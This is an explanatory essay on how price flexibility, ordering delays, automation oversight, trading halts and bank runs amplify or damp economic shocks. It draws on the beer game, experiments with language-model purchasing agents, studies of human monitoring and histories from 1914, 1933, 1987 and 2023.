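A firm that borrows £1 million for a year at 3 per cent owes £1.03 million at the end. If it expects its own prices to fall by 4 per cent over the year, it expects to have to sell about 7 per cent more goods to repay the loan than it would need to sell to raise £1 million today. That 7 per cent is the real interest rate, which is roughly the nominal (stated) rate minus expected inflation. Expected deflation therefore makes borrowing more expensive even if the bank doesn't change its rate. Firms put off investment and households put off large purchases, so demand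 falls and prices fall further.

Existing debts add a second amplifying loop, which is central to Irving Fisher's explanation of the Depression in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). In his account, frightened debtors sell what they own to repay loans. The repayments shrink the money supply and the sales push prices down, so businesses lose net worth and some go bankrupt. Profits, output and employment fall, and people begin to hoard money. Finally, nominal interest rates fall while real rates rise.

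Repaying debt can be sensible for each debtor but leave debtors worse off as a group. If they pay off £20 of every £100 they owe, but the sales they make to raise the money push prices down by 25 per cent, the real burden of their debts increases, because the remaining £80 is worth almost £107 at the old prices.

This second loop requires both fast prices and a slow contract. The debtor's income falls while her loan stays fixed in money terms. She could have kept up her payments if wages and prices had adjusted as slowly as the debt, and deflation would not have increased the debt's real burden if the debt had fallen along with prices. A retailer with repricing software and long-term loans has the combination of fast prices and slow debt that Fisher feared.

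Keynes argued in chapter 19 of *The General Theory* (1936) that cutting wages was an unreliable cure for unemployment. Lower wages might help by reducing the demand for money and so lowering interest rates, but a central bank could do the same by supplying more money. He was especially worried about wages that fall slowly, since each cut leads people to expect another. A single large cut would do less of this harm because nobody would have a reason to wait for the next one, though it would still make debts harder to repay.

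James Tobin put the two effects of prices into one model in 1975. A low price level raises demand, because the money that people hold buys more. An expected fall in prices lowers demand, because it raises the real interest rate. *Irving Fisher's debt deflation analysis* uses Tobin's distinction to compare Fisher's theory of 1933 with an earlier version from 1911. A stripped-down form of the model has three equations:

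y = -m p + e π

p' = π + f y

π' = b (p' - π)

Here y is the deviation of output from normal, p the deviation of the price level, p' actual inflation and π expected inflation. The first equation contains the two effects on demand, with strengths m and e. In the second, f is price flexibility, meaning how strongly inflation responds to a boom or slump. In the third, people revise their expectation at a rate b when actual inflation differs from it.

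The economy returns to normal only if m is greater than b times e. Price flexibility determines how fast events unfold but is not part of this condition. The table uses m = 0.5 and e = 1, so the economy returns to normal only if b is below 0.5 a year.

| How fast people revise expectations | Less flexible prices (f = 1) | More flexible prices (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.25 a year | Swings halve every 5.5 years | Swings halve every 2.8 years |
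| b = 1 a year | Swings double every 2.8 years | Swings double every 1.4 years |

More flexible prices speed up the recovery in the first row and the collapse in the second. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why both sides of the dispute can be right about different economies. They also show that expectations that adjust slowly can protect an economy, because people who take years to expect deflation do not postpone purchases to wait for lower prices.

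J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers brought this mechanism back into the debate in 1986 with *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing?*, which added the effect of expected deflation to Taylor's overlapping contracts. Their simulations suggested that more flexible wages and prices might well make US output more variable, contrary to Taylor's result.

De Long and Summers's historical evidence is weaker. In *The Changing Cyclical Variability of Economic Activity in the United States* (1986), they argued that stiffer prices may have helped steady the economy after the Second World War by preventing destabilising deflations and inflations. But they also credited automatic stabilisation by the government and easier private credit, which arrived in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the stiffer prices contributed.

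The recovery of 1933 raises a similar problem. That year's National Industrial Recovery Act let US industries agree on minimum wages and prices, and the economist Scott Sumner criticised De Long and Summers's account of its effects. In their reply, *Price-Level "Flexibility" and the Coming of the New Deal*, they accepted that his criticism had some force and said they would now put more stress on President Roosevelt's general abandonment of deflationary policy. If that change of policy ended the expectation of falling prices, the episode is evidence that expected deflation does harm, but it provides little evidence about the merits of rigid prices.

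### Monetary policy and the type of shock

A central bank can stop expected deflation from raising real interest rates by cutting its nominal rate at least as much as expected inflation falls. Suppose a slump lowers expected inflation by one percentage point if prices are sluggish and by four if they are flexible. If the bank cuts its rate by half the fall in expected inflation, the real rate rises by half a point with sluggish prices and by two points with flexible ones. If it cuts by one and a half times the fall, the real rate drops by half a point with sluggish prices and by two points with flexible ones. Flexible prices therefore magnify the effects of both weak and strong policies.

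The strong policy is limited because a central bank cannot cut its rate far below zero. If the rate was 2 per cent before the slump, the bank cannot make the six-point cut that flexible prices would require. Cutting to zero still leaves the real rate two points higher than before. With sluggish prices, the same bank would need to cut by only 1.5 points.

Bhattarai, Eggertsson and Schoenle (2018), in *Is increased price flexibility stabilizing?*, revisited De Long and Summers's question using the kind of model central banks now use, in which households and firms plan ahead. In a simple version of the model, they proved that more flexible prices make output more volatile after a demand shock if monetary policy does not respond strongly to inflation. After a supply shock, such as a change in productivity, more flexible prices always make output more volatile.

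Flexible prices can make output more volatile after a supply shock, but the added volatility may be welcome. When a new machine lets a factory produce more, flexible prices fall at once and customers buy the extra goods, while slow prices hold sales back. Output moves more when prices are flexible, but it moves towards what the economy can now produce. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore also examined welfare, and found that more flexible prices often reduce it, even under the best available monetary policy, if that policy cannot achieve full efficiency. They reached similar results when wages were also slow to change and when firms acted on old information. These results depend on the model, but they remove the general presumption that faster price adjustment makes an economy more stable.

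### When a slow contract buys time

As with the annual supplier review, whether a slow contract helps depends first on how long the shock lasts. Suppose the price of steel rises by 10 per cent, and buyers have annual contracts that come up for renewal evenly over the year. After three months, a quarter have renewed at the higher price. If the price then falls back, the other three-quarters have avoided two pointless adjustments, and so have their customers. If the rise is permanent, those three-quarters are still using steel as though it were at the old price, and their suppliers bear the difference until the contracts end.

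In the second case, the adjustment has built up during the contract, and the renewal dates determine how quickly it takes effect. If the dates are staggered, prices rise a little each month, but the effects persist for a long time, as in Taylor's model. If every contract ends on 31 December, the whole increase takes effect on one day. The increase can come sooner if a supplier's fixed-price commitments bankrupt it, as can happen with fixed electricity tariffs.

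A contract that adjusts slowly can be useful even when the shock is permanent, if somebody uses the time to respond. Wages that hold steady for a year let most households keep paying their debts while the central bank cuts interest rates, and they give people less reason to expect deflation. If the bank has already cut its rate to zero and the government does nothing, steady wages may still prevent Fisher's spiral, but firms that cannot afford them will keep cutting jobs.

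## Experiments: ordering under delay and watching over automation

Psychologists and management researchers have run experiments to test two assumptions. The first, used in the equations for delayed loops, is that a buyer responds only to the stock she can see. The second, which people often make when arguing for human oversight, is that a person who watches a machine will notice when it goes wrong.

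### The beer game

The best-known experiment on ordering under delay is the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer arrives three or four weeks after an order at the earliest, and later if the supplier has run out. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and the players are not allowed to talk to one another. Each case in stock costs the team $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

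*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper behind his 1989 article of the same name, analysed 11 games with 44 players in total. Customers ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else disturbed the system, but orders and stocks went through a large swing that lasted 21 weeks on average.

| Player | Highest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders | Lowest and highest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
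|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | -25 and 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | -46 and 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | -45 and 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | -23 and 50 | $380 | $54 |

The figures are averages over the 11 games, and a negative stock is a backlog of unfilled orders. The average team spent $2,028. Sterman found the $204 benchmark by simulating a simple ordering rule that used only information the players had, and searching for the settings with the lowest cost.

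The same rule, with different settings for each player, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the players' orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target - stock - b × goods on order)

Here a is the gain, and b is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account, from 0 for a player who forgets an order until it arrives to 1 for a player who counts every case on its way. Costs were lowest when a and b were both 1, because a player who counts everything on order can safely correct the whole shortage at once. The average player had a gain of 0.26 and counted only 34 per cent of the goods on order. Five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds.

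The factory player in a team called Grizzly ignored goods on order and ordered about two-thirds of the visible shortage each week. Brewing took three weeks, so three such orders were under way before the first arrived. Factory orders peaked at 50 cases a week, although the distributor never ordered more than 20, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. The factory player in a team called Suds, by contrast, counted everything on order and corrected about a third of the shortage each week. The Suds distributor ordered more erratically than Grizzly's, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

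After the games, the players drew what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell steeply. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, and few suspected their own decisions had caused the swings. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignores goods on order from ordering too much.

### Faster reviews and goods on order

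Suppose a buyer is 100 units short of a part, her regular orders cover daily use, and a new order takes 30 days to arrive. If she reviews the stock once a month and orders whatever is missing, she orders 100 units, and they arrive just before her next review. If a program applies her rule every day, the stock is still 100 units short at each of 30 daily reviews, so the program orders 3,000 units before the first 100 arrive. The table shows how many units each rule orders in those 30 days.

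| Share of goods on order that the rule counts | Monthly review | Daily review | Hourly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3,000 | 72,000 |
| 34 per cent | 100 | 294 | 294 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Counting all goods on order removes the error at any speed. Counting only 34 per cent of them, like Sterman's average player, limits the error, because the program stops ordering once 34 per cent of the goods on order equals the shortage. Ordering a smaller share of the shortage each day is less effective. A program that ignores goods on order but requests only a thirtieth of the visible shortage each day still orders 100 units in the first 30 days, then keeps ordering while they arrive and ends up with a surplus of about 48.

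The buyer's rule was faulty from the start, but her monthly schedule kept the fault from doing harm. A firm that automates a slow routine may therefore discover errors the old schedule had hidden.

Inventory software usually records open orders, and Sterman did not believe that real managers forget their own. He thought the problem was that firms know too little about one another. If ten developers each see that a city is short of 100 offices, and each starts building 100, the city will get 1,000, even though every developer has counted its own projects correctly. Sterman notes that commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components are all prone to instability, and that in all three, delays are long and firms know little about their competitors' plans.

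### From the classroom to real supply chains

Orders can also vary more further up a supply chain even when every manager acts sensibly. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyses four causes of this increase in variability, which it calls the bullwhip effect.

One cause is how firms infer demand from orders. Suppose a retailer who sells 100 units a week keeps four weeks' sales in stock. If sales rise to 110 and she expects them to stay there, she orders 110 to replace what she sold and 40 to raise her stock. A wholesaler with the same policy sees orders rise from 100 to 150 and so orders 350, which means a 10 per cent rise in retail sales has led to a 250 per cent rise in the wholesaler's orders.

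Rationing has a similar effect. If a supplier in a shortage delivers only half of each order, customers have a reason to order twice what they need, and these extra orders disappear when the shortage ends. Firms that order in monthly batches also turn steady sales into uneven orders. Temporary discounts lead customers to stock up and then buy nothing for a while. Software that orders daily reduces batching, but it may respond more quickly to a chance rise in sales.

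*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, an article for managers by the same three researchers, gives the example of Pampers nappies. Retail sales varied only moderately, but executives at Procter & Gamble were surprised by how much distributors' orders varied.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the usual operational causes from the beer game and told all the players how likely each level of demand was. Orders still varied more further up the supply chain, so people's ordering habits contribute to the bullwhip effect.

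Swings do not grow in every industry, however. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (2007), compared the variance of what US industries took in or produced with the variance of what they sold. Wholesale industries amplified the swings, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth it, as a toy factory does when it works all year for Christmas. These are industry totals, so swings at different firms may partly cancel out. The growth is also uneven in Sterman's figures on US production from 1947 to 1987, where output varied around its trend by about 6 per cent for both consumer and intermediate goods, and by 10 per cent for materials.

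The tenfold excess cost in Sterman's games is therefore a poor estimate of what firms lose. His players each staked $1, played for about 90 minutes and could not call their suppliers. The low stakes may matter little, since Sterman cites several experiments in which larger rewards did not improve performance. The use of students is not a serious problem either, because Sterman's players included executives, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which students and managers performed comparably.

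The short session is a greater limitation, because Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with repeated practice. An experienced buyer should therefore do better than a first-time player, though she may lose some of that advantage in a kind of shortage she has never seen. The game also has no prices, so it is weak evidence about share trading, where a higher price can attract sellers within milliseconds.

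### Language models as buyers

Some firms have begun to use AI agents in purchasing, and researchers have tested such agents in the beer game. The agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Long and colleagues gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of teams of students, more than 100 in total, at Georgia Tech. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, had 33 per cent lower costs than the student teams. Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 77 per cent lower costs.

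Long and colleagues repeated each 25-week game 30 times with the same customer orders and instructions. The results differed widely between runs, which the averages do not show.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
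| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Orders varied little between runs at the retailer, but much more at the distributor and the factory. This happened even when customers ordered four cases every week, so the agents created the variation themselves. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, and that asking repeatedly only reproduced their tendency to overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on order.

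Training was more effective. The researchers ran simulated games with random demand and trained Qwen-3 to favour the decisions that led to lower costs. A fixed budget that limited the size of each order also cut costs without any training, by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for Qwen-3, which rarely needed the limit.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that GPT and DeepSeek agents gave too little weight to goods on order, as people do. When the researchers replaced one agent above the retailer with a stronger reasoning model, costs at that position fell, but the supply chain's total cost rose. A firm that upgrades its purchasing agent could save money at the expense of its suppliers and customers.

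This harm disappeared when the agents could see one another's stocks and backlogs, and orders also became steadier in every team. Long and colleagues found that telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs, but sharing information about stocks and goods on order often made the swings worse. The two experiments used different models and patterns of demand, so a firm would have to test which data help its own agents.

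The content of the messages matters too. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents that explained their orders to one another in ordinary language incurred a cost of $7,300 after customer demand doubled. When they also shared how their decisions would change with circumstances, the cost fell to $4,251 and the chain settled within three or four rounds instead of ten or more.

Results with one model may not hold for another. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an agent play the retailer while fixed rules ran the other three positions. They tried nine ways of organising the agent's reasoning. Having several copies of the model discuss the decision led to the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3, about 19,400, and the highest with GPT-4.1, about 54,700. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

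Researchers also use language models as cheap substitutes for human players. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used language models to repeat nine human experiments on business operations. The models mostly reproduced the direction of the effects, but often missed the spread of human answers, including the extremes. A supply chain simulated with language models may therefore be a poor guide to how bad a panic among real buyers could get.

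### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A person whom a firm assigns to catch an agent's occasional extreme order is likely to lose attention over time. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the rare double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

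Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), covers experiments on two problems with how people oversee automation. In their account, complacency means that people monitor an automated process less closely than they should, typically because they are busy with other tasks. Automation bias means that they rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. They may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or instructions do not eliminate them.

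Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that usually told them when to act. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

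These figures apply only when the aid was wrong. If a person acts on every correct prompt and catches 59 per cent of the events that the aid misses, she does better with the aid than without it only if the aid detects more than about 93 per cent of events. This calculation omits harm from wrong advice, which would raise the threshold.

People learn to dismiss alarms that are often false. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode warnings about a mistaken order, and the order reached the market.

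Experiments on approving an AI agent's actions are newer and fewer. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent drew up a plan, then carried it out, and people could take part at both stages. This worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out, but they too easily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. The employee with four hundred purchase orders to approve each day has the same problem, since a wrong order usually looks much like a right one.

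### Taking back control

Even a person who notices a problem needs time to intervene. The most extensive measurements come from automated driving, where the car signals the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let drivers choose when to take over in non-urgent situations, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

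The slow responses matter most when an error is growing. A trading error that doubles every ten seconds grows by about a fifth in 2.7 seconds, but to almost six times its original size in 25.7 seconds.

A trading firm should expect longer delays than these. The driver hears an alarm, sees the road and already has the controls in front of her. An engineer at a trading firm may first have to find out which program is at fault and whether stopping it would leave the firm with a large unhedged position. A purchasing manager has more time, provided she notices the wrong order before the supplier ships it.

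Machines also fail more often in laboratory studies of monitoring than in ordinary work. An experiment may include several failures in an hour, while an employee who approves purchases may see one serious error a year. She has more at stake than a student in an experiment and may have colleagues who check her work, but the rarity of errors probably makes her less watchful. Airport security services deal with this problem by inserting fictitious images of weapons into X-ray displays. A firm could similarly add faulty orders to the approval queue, block them from reaching suppliers, and count how many its reviewers catch.

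## History: market closures, bank runs and the crash of 1987

Experiments measure how long one person needs to take back control. In a financial crisis, a central bank, a legislature or several hundred companies may have to act, and they need hours or days. Closing exchanges or banks has sometimes given them that time. The results depended heavily on what they did with that time and on whether anyone expected the closure.

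### Nineteen weeks without a stock exchange

On 31 July 1914, as war spread in Europe, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading less than fifteen minutes before the opening bell. Share trading on its floor did not resume until 12 December. Europeans owned large amounts of American securities, and most observers expected them to sell. Henry Noble, the exchange's president, compared the exchange to the teller's window at a bank facing a run. *The Great War, the NYSE and a Legacy of Strength* (Advisor Perspectives, 2014) quotes his explanation that the exchange closed to gain time.

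The government needed time to finish building a central bank. Congress had created the Federal Reserve in December 1913, but its regional Reserve Banks did not open until 16 November 1914. Silber's *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* (2003) argues that Treasury Secretary William McAdoo kept the exchange closed until they were ready. In the meantime, banks issued about $386 million in emergency currency under an older law. ThinkAdvisor's *Stocks, Gold and War* (2009) credits the closure and the emergency currency with keeping the banks liquid and the country on the gold standard.

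Much of the harm from the closure fell on investors who needed to sell. From 12 August, the exchange's clearing house matched buyers and sellers by hand, but only at or above the prices of 30 July. When market prices fell below that floor, trading through the clearing house almost stopped. Sellers went to New Street, behind the exchange, where about 35 brokers traded for cash outdoors. In the autumn, these brokers handled about 8,000 to 12,000 shares on an average day, compared with about 250,000 a day in the same stocks before the closure.

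Most newspapers refused to print New Street's prices, but Silber found quotations for 28 days in the exchange's own records. The average spread was 2.47 per cent of the price, compared with 1.34 per cent on the exchange before the closure. Prices were about 2.5 per cent below their July level in September and nearly 9 per cent below it in late October. The *Wall Street Journal* had likened New Street to places where desperate sellers accepted discounts of 30 or 40 per cent.

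These modest falls could mean that the closure prevented a collapse, or that no collapse was coming. A smaller New York exchange opened for half an hour on 31 July and traded six of the shares. Three rose and three fell, only one of them by more than 2 per cent. But half an hour of trading in six shares is weak evidence of what European holders would have done in four months of open trading. New Street prices do not resolve the question either, because they came from a small market that large foreign sellers could not easily use.

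### The bank holiday of 1933

On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan closed all the state's banks to prevent one in Detroit from failing. The closure made the run worse in other states, where people concluded that their own banks were unsafe and hurried to withdraw cash. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) shows that currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March, and that almost all of the increase came after the Michigan closure.

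The delay in Washington did only harm. According to Financial History (2023), the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, would not act without public support from his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, who said he lacked the authority. Roosevelt took office on 4 March and halted all banking transactions from Monday 6 March, first for four days and then for a week.

Officials used the week to change what depositors could expect when the banks reopened. On 9 March, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which let the Reserve Banks issue new currency against ordinary bank assets instead of gold. Some Reserve Banks were reluctant to lend to weak banks, so on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses on those loans. He explained the reopening on the radio the next evening. Sound banks began to reopen on 13 March, and by the end of the month the public had returned $1.18 billion,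 two-thirds of what it had withdrawn since early February.

Silber argues that the law and the promise together amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks. Depositors who trusted the guarantee did not have to trust the bank examinations. This would explain why the plan worked even though, as the economist Barrie Wigmore objected, nobody could properly examine thousands of banks in a week.

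Peter Temin and Wigmore give the holiday little credit for the economic recovery. They date the turnaround in share prices to Roosevelt's later commitment to raise prices and let the dollar fall. Silber replies that they overlooked 15 March, when the stock exchange reopened and the Dow Jones index of leading shares stood 15.34 per cent above its level of 3 March. That was about twice the usual movement over eight trading days. The rise is good evidence that investors welcomed the events of those twelve days, but it does not show how much of it was due to the closure, the law or the speech, since all three fell within that period.

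Nobody could use a bank to make a payment during the holiday, and some customers waited much longer for their banks to reopen. On 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed. That is about two and a half times the average number that suspended business each year from 1930 to 1932.

Michigan's closure and Roosevelt's came three weeks apart in the same panic, so they are the closest thing to a comparison in these histories. Michigan's closure left depositors in other states free to withdraw their money and gave them no new reason to trust a bank. Roosevelt's stopped withdrawals everywhere and ended with a guarantee. Because the closures differed in both respects, it's impossible to tell how much the nationwide stop would have achieved without the guarantee.

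### How portfolio insurance amplified the fall of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of large US shares fell by about 20 per cent. President Reagan appointed a task force to investigate, known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) combines the commission's findings with those of the SEC and the exchanges.

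Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting an investor's losses. A computer model worked out how much of a fund to hold in shares, with less in shares as prices fell. Under a simplified rule, a $100 million fund that must not fall below $80 million keeps three times its $20 million cushion in shares, or $60 million, and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the fund loses $6 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, but the fund still holds $54 million in shares, so it sells $12 million.

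That is sensible for one fund, but if many funds follow such rules, their sales push the price down and trigger more sales. Suppose every 1 per cent fall leads insurers to sell enough to lower prices by another 0.5 per cent. An initial fall of 5 per cent then leads to falls of 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on, and prices end up 10 per cent lower. If each fall causes another at least as large, the selling stops only when the insurers have no more to sell or other buyers step in.

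Insurers usually sold futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date for a price agreed now. Futures on the S&P 500 traded in Chicago and were cheaper to trade than the shares. When futures fell below the value of the shares in New York, other traders bought the futures and sold the shares to profit from the gap. This index arbitrage kept prices in the two markets close, so the insurers' selling in Chicago led to selling in New York.

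The insurers themselves were fairly slow. They ran their models periodically and traded in batches, because constant adjustment was laborious and expensive. By Friday 16 October, the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 9 per cent in a week, and the insurers had not yet made sales that their models required. Some other institutions expected these sales and wanted to sell first. The insurers still had sales to make when markets reopened on Monday, and selling resumed on a much larger scale.

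### Late prices and late payments

Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had a market maker, called a specialist, who was responsible for trading in it. On the morning of Monday 19 October 1987, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many specialists did not open trading for the first hour. At 10 o'clock, 95 stocks that made up 30 per cent of the S&P 500's value had still not opened. The published index therefore used their Friday prices, while futures on the index had opened on time and fallen.

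Suppose an index contains ten equally weighted shares that closed on Friday at 100 and are now worth 90. Seven have opened at 90, but the index still counts the other three at 100, so it stands at 93 while futures trade at 90. A trader who sells the shares and buys the futures expects to gain three points, but the gap exists only because three of the prices are old. Arbitragers in New York made this mistake. They sent orders to sell at whatever price they could get, then found that the shares had opened far lower than they expected. They tried to cover themselves by buying futures, which caused a brief rebound until selling by insurers and other institutions overwhelmed it.

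Record volume also overloaded the systems that handled orders. Reports of completed trades reached investors more than an hour late, so they did not know whether their limit orders had gone through or whether to set new limits. Selling was concentrated, with the ten largest sellers accounting for half of the futures volume that did not come from market makers. One institution sold $1.1 billion of shares in thirteen blocks. The futures contract ended the day down 29 per cent.

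Shortly after one o'clock, news broke that the SEC chairman had spoken of a possible "very temporary" halt in trading. Traders feared they would be unable to sell their shares during a closure, and reportedly sold more. Like Michigan's bank closure, the prospect of a halt gave people a reason to get out while they could. If a rule had fixed the conditions and length of a halt in advance, traders would not have had to guess at them, though traders may also rush to sell as prices approach a known limit.

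Payments caused further trouble. A futures trader has to deposit margin, a sum that covers possible losses, and top it up when the price moves against her. The clearing house, which stood between buyers and sellers, collected from everyone with losses before it paid anyone with gains. A firm that lost $10 million on one position and gained $10 million on another therefore had to find $10 million for several hours, even though it had lost nothing overall. On Tuesday 20 October, two members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house had still not received their money by noon, when such payments were usually complete. False rumours spread that the clearing house was insolvent, and some investors stayed away from the exchange.

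### The night of 19 October and the circuit breakers

The New York market closed at four on Monday afternoon. At 8.41 the next morning, before the market reopened, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply liquidity to the financial system. It also lent to the market earlier in the day and on a larger scale than usual, and relaxed its rules for lending government bonds.

The Federal Reserve also pressed commercial banks to keep lending to firms that needed cash. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* quotes Ben Bernanke, later the central bank's chairman, as reasoning that these loans must have looked unprofitable to the banks, since otherwise they would not have needed persuading. Each bank acting alone would therefore have had reason to hold back, which would have left other firms unable to pay. Officials could telephone a few large banks overnight and ask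 them to act together, but doing so took longer than the time between two computer-generated sell orders.

Share prices rose when New York opened on Tuesday, even though foreign markets had fallen steeply overnight, but the rise didn't last. Specialists stopped trading in about 7 per cent of shares at some point that day, and the exchange had barred index arbitragers from its automated order system, so futures and share prices could move separately. Chicago's options exchange suspended trading in index contracts at 11.45, and its futures exchange did so at 12.15. Shares then began to recover, but fell again after the futures market reopened just after one o'clock. Prices began a lasting rise later in the afternoon, once enough companies had announced that they would buy back their own shares. The first companies had announced this on Monday, but others needed that night and the next morning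 to decide.

The pattern around midday is weak evidence that futures trading was pulling shares down, because it comes from one suspension of less than an hour, on a day when the Federal Reserve, the banks and the companies were all intervening. The effect of the overnight closure is just as hard to judge, because no one knows how Tuesday's market would have behaved without the announcement, or with one made without a night to prepare. The histories establish that institutions used the closure to take steps that needed hours, but not how much further prices would have fallen if trading had continued.

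During the crash of October 1987, trading halts were improvised. Individual specialists, the Chicago exchanges and overloaded machines each interrupted trading at different times, so one market was often open while another that depended on it was closed. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers that would apply to shares, futures and options together, and US exchanges introduced coordinated halts in October 1988. A common halt also gives clearing houses time to collect and pay margin. Gould (1988), a senior Treasury official, had warned in testimony in June 1988 that narrow limits would close markets often and do more harm than good, because prices must be free to reach a new level.

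### The speed of bank runs

The faster depositors can move money, the less time overseers have to respond to a run. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the runs of 2023 with the worst of 1984 and 2008. The last column shows the average outflow per business day for each run.

| Bank | Run began | Share of deposits insured | Outflow | Average outflow per business day |
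|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 7 May 1984 | 15% | 30% in 7 business days | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | 8 September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% in 12 business days | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | 15 September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% in 15 business days | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25% in 1 day | 25% |
| Signature Bank | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20% in 1 day | 20% |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% in about 5–10 business days | 6–11% |

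Continental's ten largest creditors each supplied almost $300 million, together 9 per cent of its funds, which implies that the run took roughly $10 billion in all. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in ten hours (Jones, 2024, *Global watchdog to report in October on how social media fuels bank*, Reuters). Its customers had asked to withdraw another 62 per cent of deposits, around $100 billion, the next day, but regulators closed the bank first.

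A bank that could pay out 15 per cent of its deposits before having to sell assets or borrow would last more than three weeks at Washington Mutual's average pace of withdrawals, three and a half business days at Continental's, and about six hours at Silicon Valley Bank's. Authorities can negotiate a rescue in three weeks, but in six hours they can do little more than use arrangements they already have.

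The St. Louis Fed doubts that smartphones account for much of the difference. Large companies drove all these runs, and they could already move money electronically by the late 1970s. A transfer through the Federal Reserve took a few minutes in 1977. Irvine Sprague, an official at the federal deposit insurer during Continental's run in 1984, wrote in 1986 that the bank's lobby was calm while withdrawal orders poured into the wire room. Even cheques took a little under two days on average in the 1970s. Newer technology may therefore have sped up withdrawals by hours or a day or two, mostly for households and small firms.

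The depositors were more unusual. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were young technology companies with the same venture capital backers. The backers advised them to withdraw, and the companies exchanged messages during the run. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. Depositors who know one another and hold large uninsured sums can react at almost the same time, like funds that follow the same selling rule.

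The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, included these cases in a survey of more than 70 banks that had faced runs, published in *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024). The median outflow was 1 per cent of deposits a day in earlier runs and 7 per cent in the recent ones. In the three fastest runs, banks lost 20 to 30 per cent of deposits a day.

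That comparison exaggerates the change. The three fastest runs lasted a single day before the authorities stepped in, so their average is also their peak, whereas the average for a longer run includes its slower days. When the Board compared peak days, it found that the fastest recent runs were two to three times as fast as any earlier run for which it had figures, though it had figures for only a few. The survey also relied mostly on public information, so it may omit banks that survived runs without publicity.

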